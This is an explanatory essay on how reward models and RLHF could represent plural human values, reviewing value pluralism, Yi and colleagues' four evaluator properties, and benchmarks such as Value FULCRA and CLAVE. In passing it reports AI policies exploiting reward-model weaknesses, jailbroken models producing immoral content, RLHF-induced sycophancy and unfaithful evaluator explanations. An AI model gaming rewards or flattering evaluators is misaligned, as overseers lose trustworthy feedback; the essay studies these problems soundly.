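# What a Reward Model Needs in Order to Represent Plural Human Values

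## Reward models, human feedback and plural values

A reward model scores the output of another AI system. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants. The assistant answers a question, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes answers similar to those that scored highly more likely. Most reward models learn to score answers from records of which answers people preferred. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

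The people who supply those preferences have different values, and so do the people who use the finished assistant. Whether one model's scores can reflect many people's values depends first on what the scores record.

### Training from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. These steps became the standard method for building assistants.

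The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Imitation is limited because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, ideal answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct response. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

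The next step was therefore to have the contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Every two answers in a ranking form a preference pair, which records the prompt, both answers and which one the person preferred. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The researchers then fitted a reward model to predict these choices.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts and receives a score for each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to maximise the average, over prompts x and responses y, of

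reward(x, y) − τ × (distance of the policy from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses and that people would not like. Because of the penalty, the finished assistant's behaviour depends on both the reward and the model that training started from.

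Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia and followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor to save money, although contractors disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models were only slightly less accurate at predicting the fifth group's preferences (69.6%) than those of the groups they were trained on (72.4%). They had evidently learned more than individual quirks, but all five groups belonged to one small, screened team, so the result provides little evidence about anyone outside it.

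Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and AI systems now supply many of the preference labels. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that academic studies find AI-generated preference data perform about as well as human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive asset.

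### From choices to scores

Fitting a reward model to preference pairs requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Suppose a user asks whether the city should expand car-free streets, a question that Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use as an illustration. Response A recommends expansion with some exemptions, and response B recommends keeping the present access for cars. If the reward model gives them the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula predicts

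P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With scores of 3 and 2, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the total of the negative logarithms of the choices' probabilities. When A scores one point higher than B, each record of someone choosing A adds 0.31 to that total, while each record of someone choosing B adds 1.31 and moves the two scores closer together. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, its score ends up about one point above B's.

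Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 3 and 2 make the same predictions as scores of 103 and 102. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a high score means only that a response beats others to the same prompt, not that it is good. The 73% fits a population in which roughly a quarter of people firmly want B equally as well as one in which everyone wavers and would pick A about three times in four, so a single score can hide disagreement.

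### Scores and written judgements

The classic reward model outputs only a number. Developers usually build it by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer with a small component that converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one score.

A generative reward model writes its evaluation as text. It receives instructions, the user's question and usually two responses, and it produces an explanation followed by a verdict. Training the policy still requires a number, which developers can extract from the verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the score for response A as the logarithm of the probability that the model generates "A" as its verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes hybrid models that produce both a written critique and a score.

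Sources disagree about which kind works better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes generative reward models as more accurate and more interpretable, whereas Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than the older kind on tests designed for reward models. The disagreement may be partly due to changes in how generative reward models are made. Developers first prompted ordinary language models for written judgements and only later trained models specially for the task, most recently with reinforcement learning.

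For plural values, a reward model's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. Lambert reproduces a widely used judging prompt whose criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Anyone can replace these with fairness or respect for tradition without collecting new preference pairs. But the model may not apply the new criteria, and its written explanation may not give the real grounds for its verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) cites recent studies in which a reward model's accuracy in picking the preferred response did not guarantee a faithful evaluation.

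### Preferences and the values behind them

A preference, in this setting, is the choice of one response over another. A value is the reason that would justify the choice, such as fairness, liberty or care for the vulnerable. (Reinforcement learning has a technical use of "value", for an estimate of future reward. Lambert warns that papers on RLHF often let the two senses run together.)

Annotators can make the same choice for different reasons, and they can share a value but choose differently. Three annotators might all prefer the answer that recommends car-free streets with exemptions: one for the sake of clean air, one because the exemptions protect disabled drivers, and one because the answer was shorter. Their choices produce identical data. Two annotators who both care about fairness might choose opposite answers because one is thinking of people who cannot afford a car and the other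 of people who cannot manage without one. A reward model trained only on these choices may predict them well and still go wrong on the next question, where clean air and disabled access conflict.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a pairwise choice does not record the annotator's reason, the strength of the preference, or any wish that neither response raised. It also gives annotators no way to separate what they would like for themselves from what they think is good for the public.

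Developers can recover some of this information by asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response. Several projects have done so, on scales of up to eight points, but they commonly reduce the answers to a simple win or loss before training. For Llama 2, Meta did use the strength of preference, requiring a wider gap in score where the preference was stronger, but it dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Missing options are harder to make up for. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

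Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people say when they aren't restricted to two options. They analysed 1,500 free-text answers from PRISM, a survey that asked English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to describe how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Even truthfulness covered several demands, as some people wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, and two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a text expressed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the variety of meanings does not depend on them.

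### Value pluralism

Value pluralism is the philosophical position that there are many fundamental values, which do not all reduce to a single master value. It is a claim about values themselves, distinct from the observation that people hold different values. Isaiah Berlin is its best-known modern defender. The opposing view, value monism, holds that only one thing, such as well-being, is ultimately good, and that liberty, honesty and other values matter as means to it or as parts of it. A monist can accept that people disagree about values and attribute the disagreement to error or differing circumstances.

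Pluralists point to choices in which something is lost even when the decision is right. A city that closes a street to clean the air may decide well and still wrong a resident who can no longer reach their door by car, and more clean air does not make up for that. Monists reply that regret over such losses is compatible with a single underlying good, of which the resident received less. They also object that if two values share no common measure, it is unclear how anyone could choose between them rationally. Pluralists usually answer that people can judge one option better, all things considered, without converting both into the same unit. None of this commits pluralists to relativism, the view that any value is as good as any other.

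*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) argues that standard alignment practice assumes monism because it trains models to maximise an averaged human preference. This is slightly too strong as a point of logic, since a single number can record the outcome of a decision among competing values without implying that they are really one value. In practice, though, a policy that maximises that number applies the same trade-off between clean air and access to every user, including those who would have chosen a different one.

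### Three maps of human values

Researchers who want to test models against differing values need a way to describe the differences. Three systems from the social sciences recur in this work. All three describe what people value without prescribing what they should value.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition tend to go together and values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded the PRISM answers with a scheme based on Schwartz's theory, but the theory did not fully cover what people want from an AI system. They had to add categories for how far the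 system should imitate a human and whether it should seek a relationship with the user.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, is narrower and deals with moral judgements. It traces them to a few intuitive concerns, which in the original version were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In American samples, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five.

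The World Values Survey has questioned people across much of the world in waves since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to draw a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each country's point on the map is an average, and Wu and Bodhwani caution that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm while missing substantial disagreement within it.

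Each system has a fixed list of dimensions, but people state their values in their own words. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for a value evaluator that can take any value statement. This is one of the four properties they ask for: generality, timeliness, pluralism and interpretability.

### Three forms of pluralism in a model

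*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three of the ways a model could take account of differing values, and most later work has adopted these definitions. The question about car-free streets shows how they differ. Suppose residents hold three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the current access.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply sets out all three positions. However, somebody has to decide where the window ends, and a window that is too wide makes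 weak views look equal to strong ones.

**Steerable pluralism** means following one specified perspective faithfully. A model told to prioritize people with limited mobility, for example, should reason from that priority to a recommendation. A change in its answer is not enough to show this, because the model may have relied on a stereotype of the group. Developers must also decide which perspectives a user may request.

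**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population gives it. If the residents split 50%, 30% and 20%, the model's answers should split the same way over many repetitions. This aim makes sense for simulating a survey but less for giving advice, because it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It also depends on the choice of population. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50–50 split but misses each group by 60 percentage points.

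A model that achieves one aim may not achieve another. Users who always see all three positions listed can't tell how common each one is, but if the model matches the shares instead, each user sees only one position at a time. Research has also favoured some aims over others. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by the population they studied, counting a paper more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism.

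These definitions describe a model that answers questions, but a reward model only scores the answers. For Overton pluralism, it would have to give a higher score to a reply that fairly covers the three positions than to one that argues for a single position. For distributional pluralism, it would have to predict how the residents' choices divide across the city, and also within each group if the groups matter. Steerable pluralism requires the ranking of replies to change when the stated priority changes, so the reward model must receive that priority as an input in addition to the prompt and the response. The input could be a value statement, a description of a culture or a profile of a person.

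## The four properties: generality, timeliness, pluralism and interpretability

A reward model that receives a value statement must determine whether a response conforms to that statement. Yi and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia described such a model in 2023, in a Chinese journal article in September and an English version in October, but did not build it. They listed four properties it should have and argued that a model with all four could supply the reward in training.

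### Scoring a response against a value

The proposed value evaluator estimates P(v | y), the probability that content y conforms to value v. In the Chinese version, Yi and colleagues use this probability directly as the reward for a response y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = P(v | y)

As with the criteria in a judging prompt, developers can change the value without collecting new preference pairs. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the result has a fixed scale, so two probabilities near zero would mean that neither response conforms to the value. The right-hand side of the formula omits the prompt, but an evaluator would need it in practice, because "Yes, that's acceptable" may be fair or grossly unfair depending on the question.

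When there are several values, Yi and colleagues add up the probabilities. A policy's degree of alignment is then the average, over prompts and the policy's responses to them, of P(v₁ | y) + P(v₂ | y) + … and so on through the list. Value statements are vague and evaluators make mistakes, so even human writing would not reach the maximum. They therefore propose a second measure, which compares the policy's response y with a human's response y* to the same prompt:

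average of Σ |P(vᵢ | y*) − P(vᵢ | y)| < ε

If the average gap is smaller than a small constant ε, the policy counts as well aligned.

Both measures involve value judgements. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for clean air and 0.4 for access, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.7. Adding the scores ranks A higher, by 1.3 to 1.2, because it gives clean air and access equal weight for every user. The comparison with human writing depends on which human wrote the answer, and it penalises a policy for scoring higher than the human. If the human's answer scores 0.6 for fairness, a policy that scores 0.9 is as far from the target as one that scores 0.3.

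### What each property requires

Generality means that the evaluator can judge any content against any value statement it receives at test time, including content unlike its training data. An evaluator may generalize across content but not across values, or the reverse. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a platform for assessing the values of language models, reports that strong proprietary models cope with varied wording but are biased towards common values, so they adapt poorly to diverse value systems. Small models fine-tuned for the task adapt better to diverse values but cope less well with varied wording. The platform therefore uses a large model to reduce a passage to a general concept, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a small model to decide which value the concept indicates, in this case achievement.

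High accuracy on familiar material doesn't prove that a model is general. Yi and colleagues cite a test of simple moral judgements in which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no special training, got 60.2% right. A model with 770 million parameters that had been trained on similar data scored far higher, but its score gives little indication of how it would handle an unfamiliar value.

Timeliness means that the evaluator can judge new content and new value statements as they arise. Yi and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that was trained only on data about fairness but must also judge justice. They allow it to learn from a small amount of new data and to change less than 1% of its parameters, but rule out large-scale retraining. This is an easy case because fairness and justice are closely related, so success would not show that the evaluator could move from fairness to sanctity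 or loyalty.

Taken literally, generality includes most of timeliness. An evaluator that can judge any value statement at test time can judge justice after training on fairness, without new data. Timeliness is a weaker requirement because it permits some retraining. An evaluator that needed 200 labelled examples for each new value could satisfy timeliness but not generality.

Timeliness is a distinct requirement when the meaning of a value changes over time. An evaluator might accept any statement and still interpret "treat men and women equally" as people did when its training texts were written. Yi and colleagues discuss such change as an obstacle to alignment but do not include it in their definition of timeliness. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) focuses on how to keep a pluralistic system up to date as society's values change, without repeating expensive training. It proposes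 a jury of reward models that vote on responses, whose composition developers can adapt.

Pluralism means that the evaluator judges differently according to the situation, culture and social background, or gives several judgements and states when each applies. If values conflict within one context, it should first try to resolve the conflict and, if it cannot, return the different judgements, each with its moral justification. For example, if asked whether expanding car-free streets with exemptions is fair to residents, it might look for an interpretation of fairness that satisfies everyone affected. If it found none, it would return one verdict based on the health of people who live beside traffic and another based on the needs of people who depend on cars.

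This property partly covers two of the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished a few months later. Judging by a given culture's standards resembles steerable pluralism, and returning several judgements resembles Overton pluralism. Distributional pluralism would also require the evaluator to report how many people hold each judgement, which this property does not. The definition also doesn't specify whose views count, which Wu and Bodhwani consider part of any claim to pluralism.

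Trying to resolve conflicts first also risks hiding them. Neuman (2026) warns in *Justice After Identity* that language models may produce polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, so that one moderate answer conceals several groups with incompatible values. Yi and colleagues offer no test for telling a resolved conflict from a concealed one.

Generality and pluralism are easier to separate. An evaluator could be general but not pluralistic if it could judge any statement about respect for elders but always applied one country's idea of respect. A pluralistic evaluator that isn't general could reproduce the differing judgements of ten countries, but only on the topics it was trained on.

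Interpretability means that the evaluator explains its judgements, for example by naming the value principle behind each one and the situations to which it applies. The English version says the explained judgements must satisfy all four properties, including interpretability, but the Chinese original mentions only generality and pluralism here, so the English wording is probably a mistake. *Value FULCRA* (2023) describes an evaluator that meets part of the interpretability requirement. It scores a response on each of a set of basic human values, so developers can see, for example, that a model does poorly on security or benevolence. It fails generality because those values don't cover demands such as "give sources for your claims".

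An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to professional settings, therefore scores a model's action separately from its stated justification. One of its categories covers answers that rely on the professional standards of the wrong field. The definition by Yi and colleagues does not explicitly require an explanation to give the real grounds for the verdict.

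### Are the four properties enough?

Yi and colleagues conclude that an evaluator with all four properties can serve as the reward in RLHF and guide the policy towards ethical alignment. They add that it would address three obstacles: values vary, alignment is hard to explain, and people may be unable to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Read modestly, the conclusion is safe, since any scoring function can serve as a reward. For the reward to produce a policy with the right values, however, four further things must be true:

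1. Somebody has supplied the right value statements.
2. The evaluator's judgements are correct, even for the unusual responses that a policy tries during training.
3. The judgements can be combined into one number for each response.
4. A policy that earns high rewards in training also acts on the values elsewhere.

None of the four properties determines which values a reward model should represent. A perfectly general evaluator can judge conformity to "treat people fairly" and to "keep outsiders away" equally well. Yi and colleagues have a separate procedure for choosing principles, which has its own difficulties.

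Correctness is closer to what the four properties are meant to provide, but even rare errors matter because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. Resistance to such exploitation could count as a fifth property. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that a jury of reward models may help, because a response that exploits a flaw in one juror still needs support from the others. The claim about supervising very capable systems also depends on correctness. When people cannot check a response, they cannot easily check the evaluator's verdict on it either, and an explanation helps them only if it is faithful.

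The assumption that the judgements combine into one number is the least secure, because of the pluralism property. Suppose three communities' standards give response A scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and response B scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A has the higher average (0.60 against 0.57), but B has the higher minimum (0.5 against 0.2). Somebody must choose between ranking by the average and ranking by the minimum before training can proceed, and Yi and colleagues do not say how. The reward also omits the justifications that accompanied the judgements.

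A low probability can also mean either that a text opposes a value or that the value is irrelevant to it. A soup recipe neither supports nor opposes justice, so P(justice | recipe) might be low, and a policy rewarded for raising it could learn to add remarks about justice to recipes. Giving the evaluator a separate "not relevant to this value" label avoids the problem, provided that the reward treats that label as neutral.

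### Judging well and acting well

Yi and colleagues themselves cast doubt on the step from reward to behaviour. They distinguish moral judgement from moral action and give a formula for each. For judgement, the language model M itself acts as the evaluator, and developers examine P(v | x; M), its assessment of whether content x conforms to value v. For action, M writes the content and a separate evaluator scores it:

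average of P(v | x), for x written by M

A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Yi and colleagues point out that leading models could recognise immoral content without special training, yet still produced it in response to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training. They also cite evidence that RLHF makes models sycophantic, inclined to give the responses evaluators favour. Such a model may give the standard answer to a moral question but violate the value behind that answer when it writes a story or analyses a case.

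Despite this gap, a value evaluator can be used as a reward, because one model judges and another acts. But neither the evaluator's accuracy, however high, nor the policy's own performance on moral quizzes is evidence of how the policy behaves. Developers have to examine what it does in ordinary tasks, where nobody has asked it about values.

### Majority support and minority values

Yi and colleagues decide which principles AI should follow by adapting Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. In their version, AI should act only on principles that a majority of humans want as universal rules for AI. These principles bind every AI system in every context. AI must also follow Kant's rule of treating people as ends and never merely as means, so one user may not use AI to dominate another.

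They propose to test a candidate principle c with the quantity

π(c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(S₁) × P(S₂)

The sums run over AI models i and tasks j. S₁ is the event that adopting c makes AI unusable or brings disaster on society, and S₂ is the event that adopting c violates the free will of most people. A principle passes if π(c) is close to zero. Applying the same test to the absence of a principle shows how urgently AI needs that principle. Without fairness, for example, AI could discriminate against everyone, since everyone belongs to some group. Yi and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities through simulated societies and adversarial testing, but acknowledge that reliable estimates would be difficult to get.

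Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, it doesn't enforce majority support. If most people would certainly reject a principle, P(S₂) is 1, but if the principle would cause no disaster, P(S₁) is 0, so the product is 0 and the principle passes. Majority consent therefore has to be a separate requirement. The formula protects minorities even less, since a principle that overrides the will of one person in ten doesn't trigger S₂.

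The majority rule conflicts with pluralism in two ways. It excludes principles that only a minority supports, while pluralism is supposed to take differing values into account. It also makes principles apply regardless of context, while a pluralistic evaluator must judge differently in different contexts. The best reconciliation is to adopt a few principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as fairness and truthfulness, and let cultures differ over how to apply them. But much disagreement is about application. Supporters and opponents of car-free streets can both appeal to fairness, so a majority vote for fairness doesn't resolve their dispute. A principle detailed enough to decide the case may have no majority behind it, or only one that imposes its view on everyone else. As Neuman notes, a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, but that support would not make the policy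 just.

### Aspirations and flaws

A more radical objection is that some values do not deserve to be rewarded, however many people hold them. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that people's preferences often reproduce the failures they say they want to escape. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called it "never justifiable" to accept a bribe in the course of one's duties. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions, and think an AI system that helped people act on them would help the institutions survive.

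Some of their figures measure beliefs or behavior rather than values. They report that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but someone can believe this and disapprove of it. Similarly, about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary. The survey answers on whether bribery is justifiable are better evidence of values, as are the majorities in many countries that reject homosexuality.

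Kazeev and Phan propose that the system aim for competence within constraints that no preference may override: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These constraints rule out a lie whatever it would gain, whereas in a sum like the one Yi and colleagues use, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for a lie. Within the constraints, Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism, both in conventions such as language and formality and in real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation.

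Pluralists can accept much of this. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) cites the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel for the view that alignment should reflect the plurality of values that groups endorse instead of imposing a single morality. This does not require rewarding every value. Sorensen and colleagues exclude unreasonable answers from the Overton window, as Kazeev and Phan recognise. A value evaluator is useful on either view, because developers must be able to detect support for caste segregation to penalise it.

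The harder dispute is over who sets the limits. Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that their floor is Western by saying that each part of it is tied to something other than opinion: accuracy to reality, competence to outcomes, honesty to what the model represents as true, and lawfulness to how predictably rules apply. But they accept that values such as gender roles have no such external benchmark. They want AI not to reproduce misogyny, but accuracy and honesty alone don't rule out every unequal view of women. Competence may not either, because they let the user's goal determine which outcome counts. They would need a further principle, such as equal dignity, to exclude such views reliably, and people disagree about substantive values of that sort.

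### Reflective equilibrium

Yi and colleagues look to the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium for a way between fixed principles and popular opinion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines reflective equilibrium as the result of repeatedly revising one's principles and judgements about particular cases until they no longer conflict. For example, someone who believes that a street closure should apply equally to all vehicles, but also that ambulances must get through, has to give up one belief or amend the principle.

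In the version that Yi and colleagues propose, a set of high-priority principles v₁, …, vₖ constrains the policy from above, so that it learns to produce responses suited to both the prompt and the principles. From below, it learns an implicit value v′ from human feedback:

v′ = the value v that maximises the average of P_human(v | x, y)

This is the value that people, on average, find best reflected in the model's responses. It is meant to let the model adapt to the culture it operates in, while the principles limit the effect of prejudices in the feedback.

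Two features bring this closer to majority rule than Rawls's method need be. The formula selects a single value by averaging over people, so if all users are pooled, the largest group will tend to determine the result. Separate calculations for each community would avoid this, but somebody would have to define the communities. The principles also take priority over judgements about particular cases, whereas in Rawls's method a firm judgement about a case can overturn a principle. Yi and colleagues do call for people to keep revising the framework of universal values after deployment, which would allow judgements to change the principles to some extent.

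*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) finds the same back-and-forth in existing training practice. It compares the raw text used in pretraining to a society's first moral intuitions, human preference data to its considered judgements, and cycles of critique and revision to the search for coherence. But a considered judgement is one that a person has reflected on, and an annotator's quick choice between two answers may not qualify.

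Neuman sees a more modest use for language models, which could compare principles, generate counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgements for people to consider. It is unsettled whether people who reason this way would end up agreeing, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* lists several attempts to study this by simulation. Two residents could each reach a fully coherent position and still disagree about the street. A reward model would then have to represent both positions, or its developers would have to choose between them.

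## Generalisation to unseen value statements

A city could let residents write down what matters to them and have one reward model judge responses by each statement. Developers cannot collect training data for every statement a resident might write, so the model has to apply statements it was not trained on. Researchers have built two kinds of model for this. Value evaluators judge whether a text supports or opposes a value, and principle-following reward models rank responses by criteria written in plain language. Both kinds have scored well in tests, but what was new to the model differed from test to test.

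### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose developers train an evaluator on texts about hiring and housing, with labels showing which texts support the statement "treat people fairly". At test time the topic could be new, for example if the texts are about car-free streets. The wording of the value could be new, as in "give nobody an undeserved advantage". The value itself could be new, such as respect for tradition. Or the developers could switch to a whole new value system, such as a religious community's code, with its own list of values and its own definitions. (Predicting the choices of new people, as in the InstructGPT test on a fifth group of contractors, is a separate problem.)

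Each kind of novelty needs its own test, and training data can leak into each test in a different way.

| What is new | Test that isolates it | How training data can leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Keep the value statements and take texts from a different source | Both sources contain the same questions or near-copies of them |
| Wording of a known value | Keep the texts and reword the value statements | The training statements already include the synonyms |
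| Value | Remove one value and its synonyms from training, then test on it | A related value gives the same verdict on most texts |
| Value system | Train on one system and test on another without new labels | The two systems share values under different names |

Pretraining can contaminate all four tests, because the language model inside an evaluator has processed a lot of text about justice and tradition before fine-tuning.

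### Classifying texts by Schwartz's values

*Value FULCRA* describes a classifier for Schwartz's ten values. The researchers took 2,500 questions designed to provoke harmful replies, each with two answers from open language models. GPT-4 labelled every answer five times, using a different prompt each time, on 58 specific items that make up the ten values. A label was +1 if the answer aligned with the item, −1 if it opposed the item and 0 if it was unrelated. A majority vote combined the five labels, and three annotators with master's degrees in psychology made corrections where GPT-4's labels were inconsistent.

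One question was how much hitmen cost. An answer warning that hiring one is illegal received +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer that listed prices received −1 for conformity and security but +1 for achievement, apparently because it completed the task.

The classifier receives the definition of one value, the question and the answer, and predicts one of the three labels. Developers run it once for each of the ten values. The most accurate version, built on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, was right 83.2% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 63.0% for benevolence to 96.3% for tradition. Some of the high figures probably reflect how rarely a value came up. Relatively few answers involved hedonism or stimulation, and five quite different models all scored between 93% and 96% on those two values, as a model might by nearly always predicting "no connection".

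Since the definition is part of the input, developers could give this classifier an eleventh value. The published test uses a held-out 10% of the data and covers only the ten values the classifier was trained on. Some test questions may also have appeared in training, because each question has two answers and the developers may not have kept them together when splitting the data. The 83.2% result therefore shows that the classifier can recognise known values in similar material, which is less than any row of the table requires.

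*Value FULCRA* proposes using the classifier as a reward model. Developers would choose a target, such as a national average from a values survey, and reward responses whose ten labels come close to it.

### Separating the concept from the verdict

Yao, Yi and Xie (2024), in *CLAVE*, developed the pairing of a large and a small model that the Value Compass platform uses. The method has three steps:

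1. A large model such as GPT-4 receives the definition of a value, a situation and a response. It extracts the general concept that bears on the value, leaving out incidental detail. For self-direction, the concept might be support for personal choice in important decisions.
2. A program compares this concept with a pool of concepts from the training examples. If one of them is similar enough, it replaces the new concept.
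3. A small fine-tuned model receives only the value's definition and the concept. It decides whether the response adheres to the value, opposes it or is unrelated to it.

The small model does not take the response as input, so unusual phrasing cannot affect it directly. The large model extracts concepts from groups of similar training examples and their labels, and the program then merges near-duplicates to form the pool.

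Yao and colleagues tested the method on ValEval, a benchmark of more than 13,000 labelled texts. It covers three value systems: Schwartz's values, Moral Foundations Theory and a list of 14 social risks such as hate speech and financial crime. Each system has three test sets. The original set comes from the same source as the training data. The perturbed set contains edited versions of those texts, some reworded without changing the value and others changed slightly so that the correct label flips. The new-source set comes from a different dataset. The new-source sets were less similar to the training texts than the original sets were, scoring between 0.51 and 0.61, compared with 0.82 to 0.88, on a scale where the training texts score 1.

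The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The social risks have two possible labels and the other systems three.

| Test set | Large model, simple prompt | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | CLAVE with Mistral-7B | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social risks: original | 84.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Social risks: perturbed | 81.2 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Social risks: new source | 89.6 | 53.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
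| Schwartz: original | 53.8 | 76.3 | 75.3 | 60.2 |
| Schwartz: perturbed | 68.1 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 68.7 |
| Schwartz: new source | 71.6 | 76.2 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| Moral foundations: original | 51.6 | 56.1 | 57.4 | 56.1 |
| Moral foundations: perturbed | 76.7 | 93.7 | 88.7 | 82.7 |
| Moral foundations: new source | 39.8 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 49.3 |

The small model's weakness is clearest on social risks. Fine-tuned alone, it fell from 88.6% to 53.5% on texts from a new source, little better than chance, while CLAVE stayed above 88%. The large model with a simple prompt did as well as CLAVE on those texts, but was more than 20 points behind it on the original Schwartz texts. CLAVE avoided both failures. On moral foundations, however, it had little advantage, and no method exceeded 54% on the new source.

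The crowd workers matched the official labels on the original Schwartz texts only 60.2% of the time, far less often than the fine-tuned models did. The annotators who revised those labels included people who had studied psychology or sociology, so a model that outscores the crowd has learned a specialist reading of Schwartz's values. That reading is useful for research based on his theory, but a reward model meant to reflect what residents mean by "security" may need the residents' own reading.

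ValEval tests new topics and new ways of expressing a value in a response, but not new values, because CLAVE trains on examples of every value in the test. Yao and colleagues say that fewer than 100 labelled samples per value are enough to adapt CLAVE to any value system, and its lead over ordinary fine-tuning was clearest with only 10 or 20 samples. But the full training sets are larger, with 100 examples for each label of each value, or roughly 200 to 300 per value. By the previous section's definitions, these results are evidence of timeliness, which permits some new data, but not of generality.

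*Value Compass Benchmarks* later used CLAVE to score 33 language models on 27 dimensions from four value systems. These were Schwartz's system, Moral Foundations Theory and two newer ones: a safety taxonomy and a set of values that researchers had derived from language models, with dimensions such as competence and character. A model's score on a value is the average of CLAVE's verdicts on many of its responses, so any systematic error in CLAVE carries over into the rankings. The platform's evaluation compared its test questions with older questionnaires and surveyed 15 users, but did not measure how accurately CLAVE applies the two newer systems.

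### General models as value judges

Developers can also prompt a general model to do the whole task, without fine-tuning. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a two-stage judge. GPT-4.1-mini identifies which Schwartz values are present in a text, and GPT-4.1 then classifies whether the text endorses, discourages or neutrally discusses each one. On 240 examples, the judge agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62. Two humans agreed at 0.75 on the narrower question of whether a value was present.

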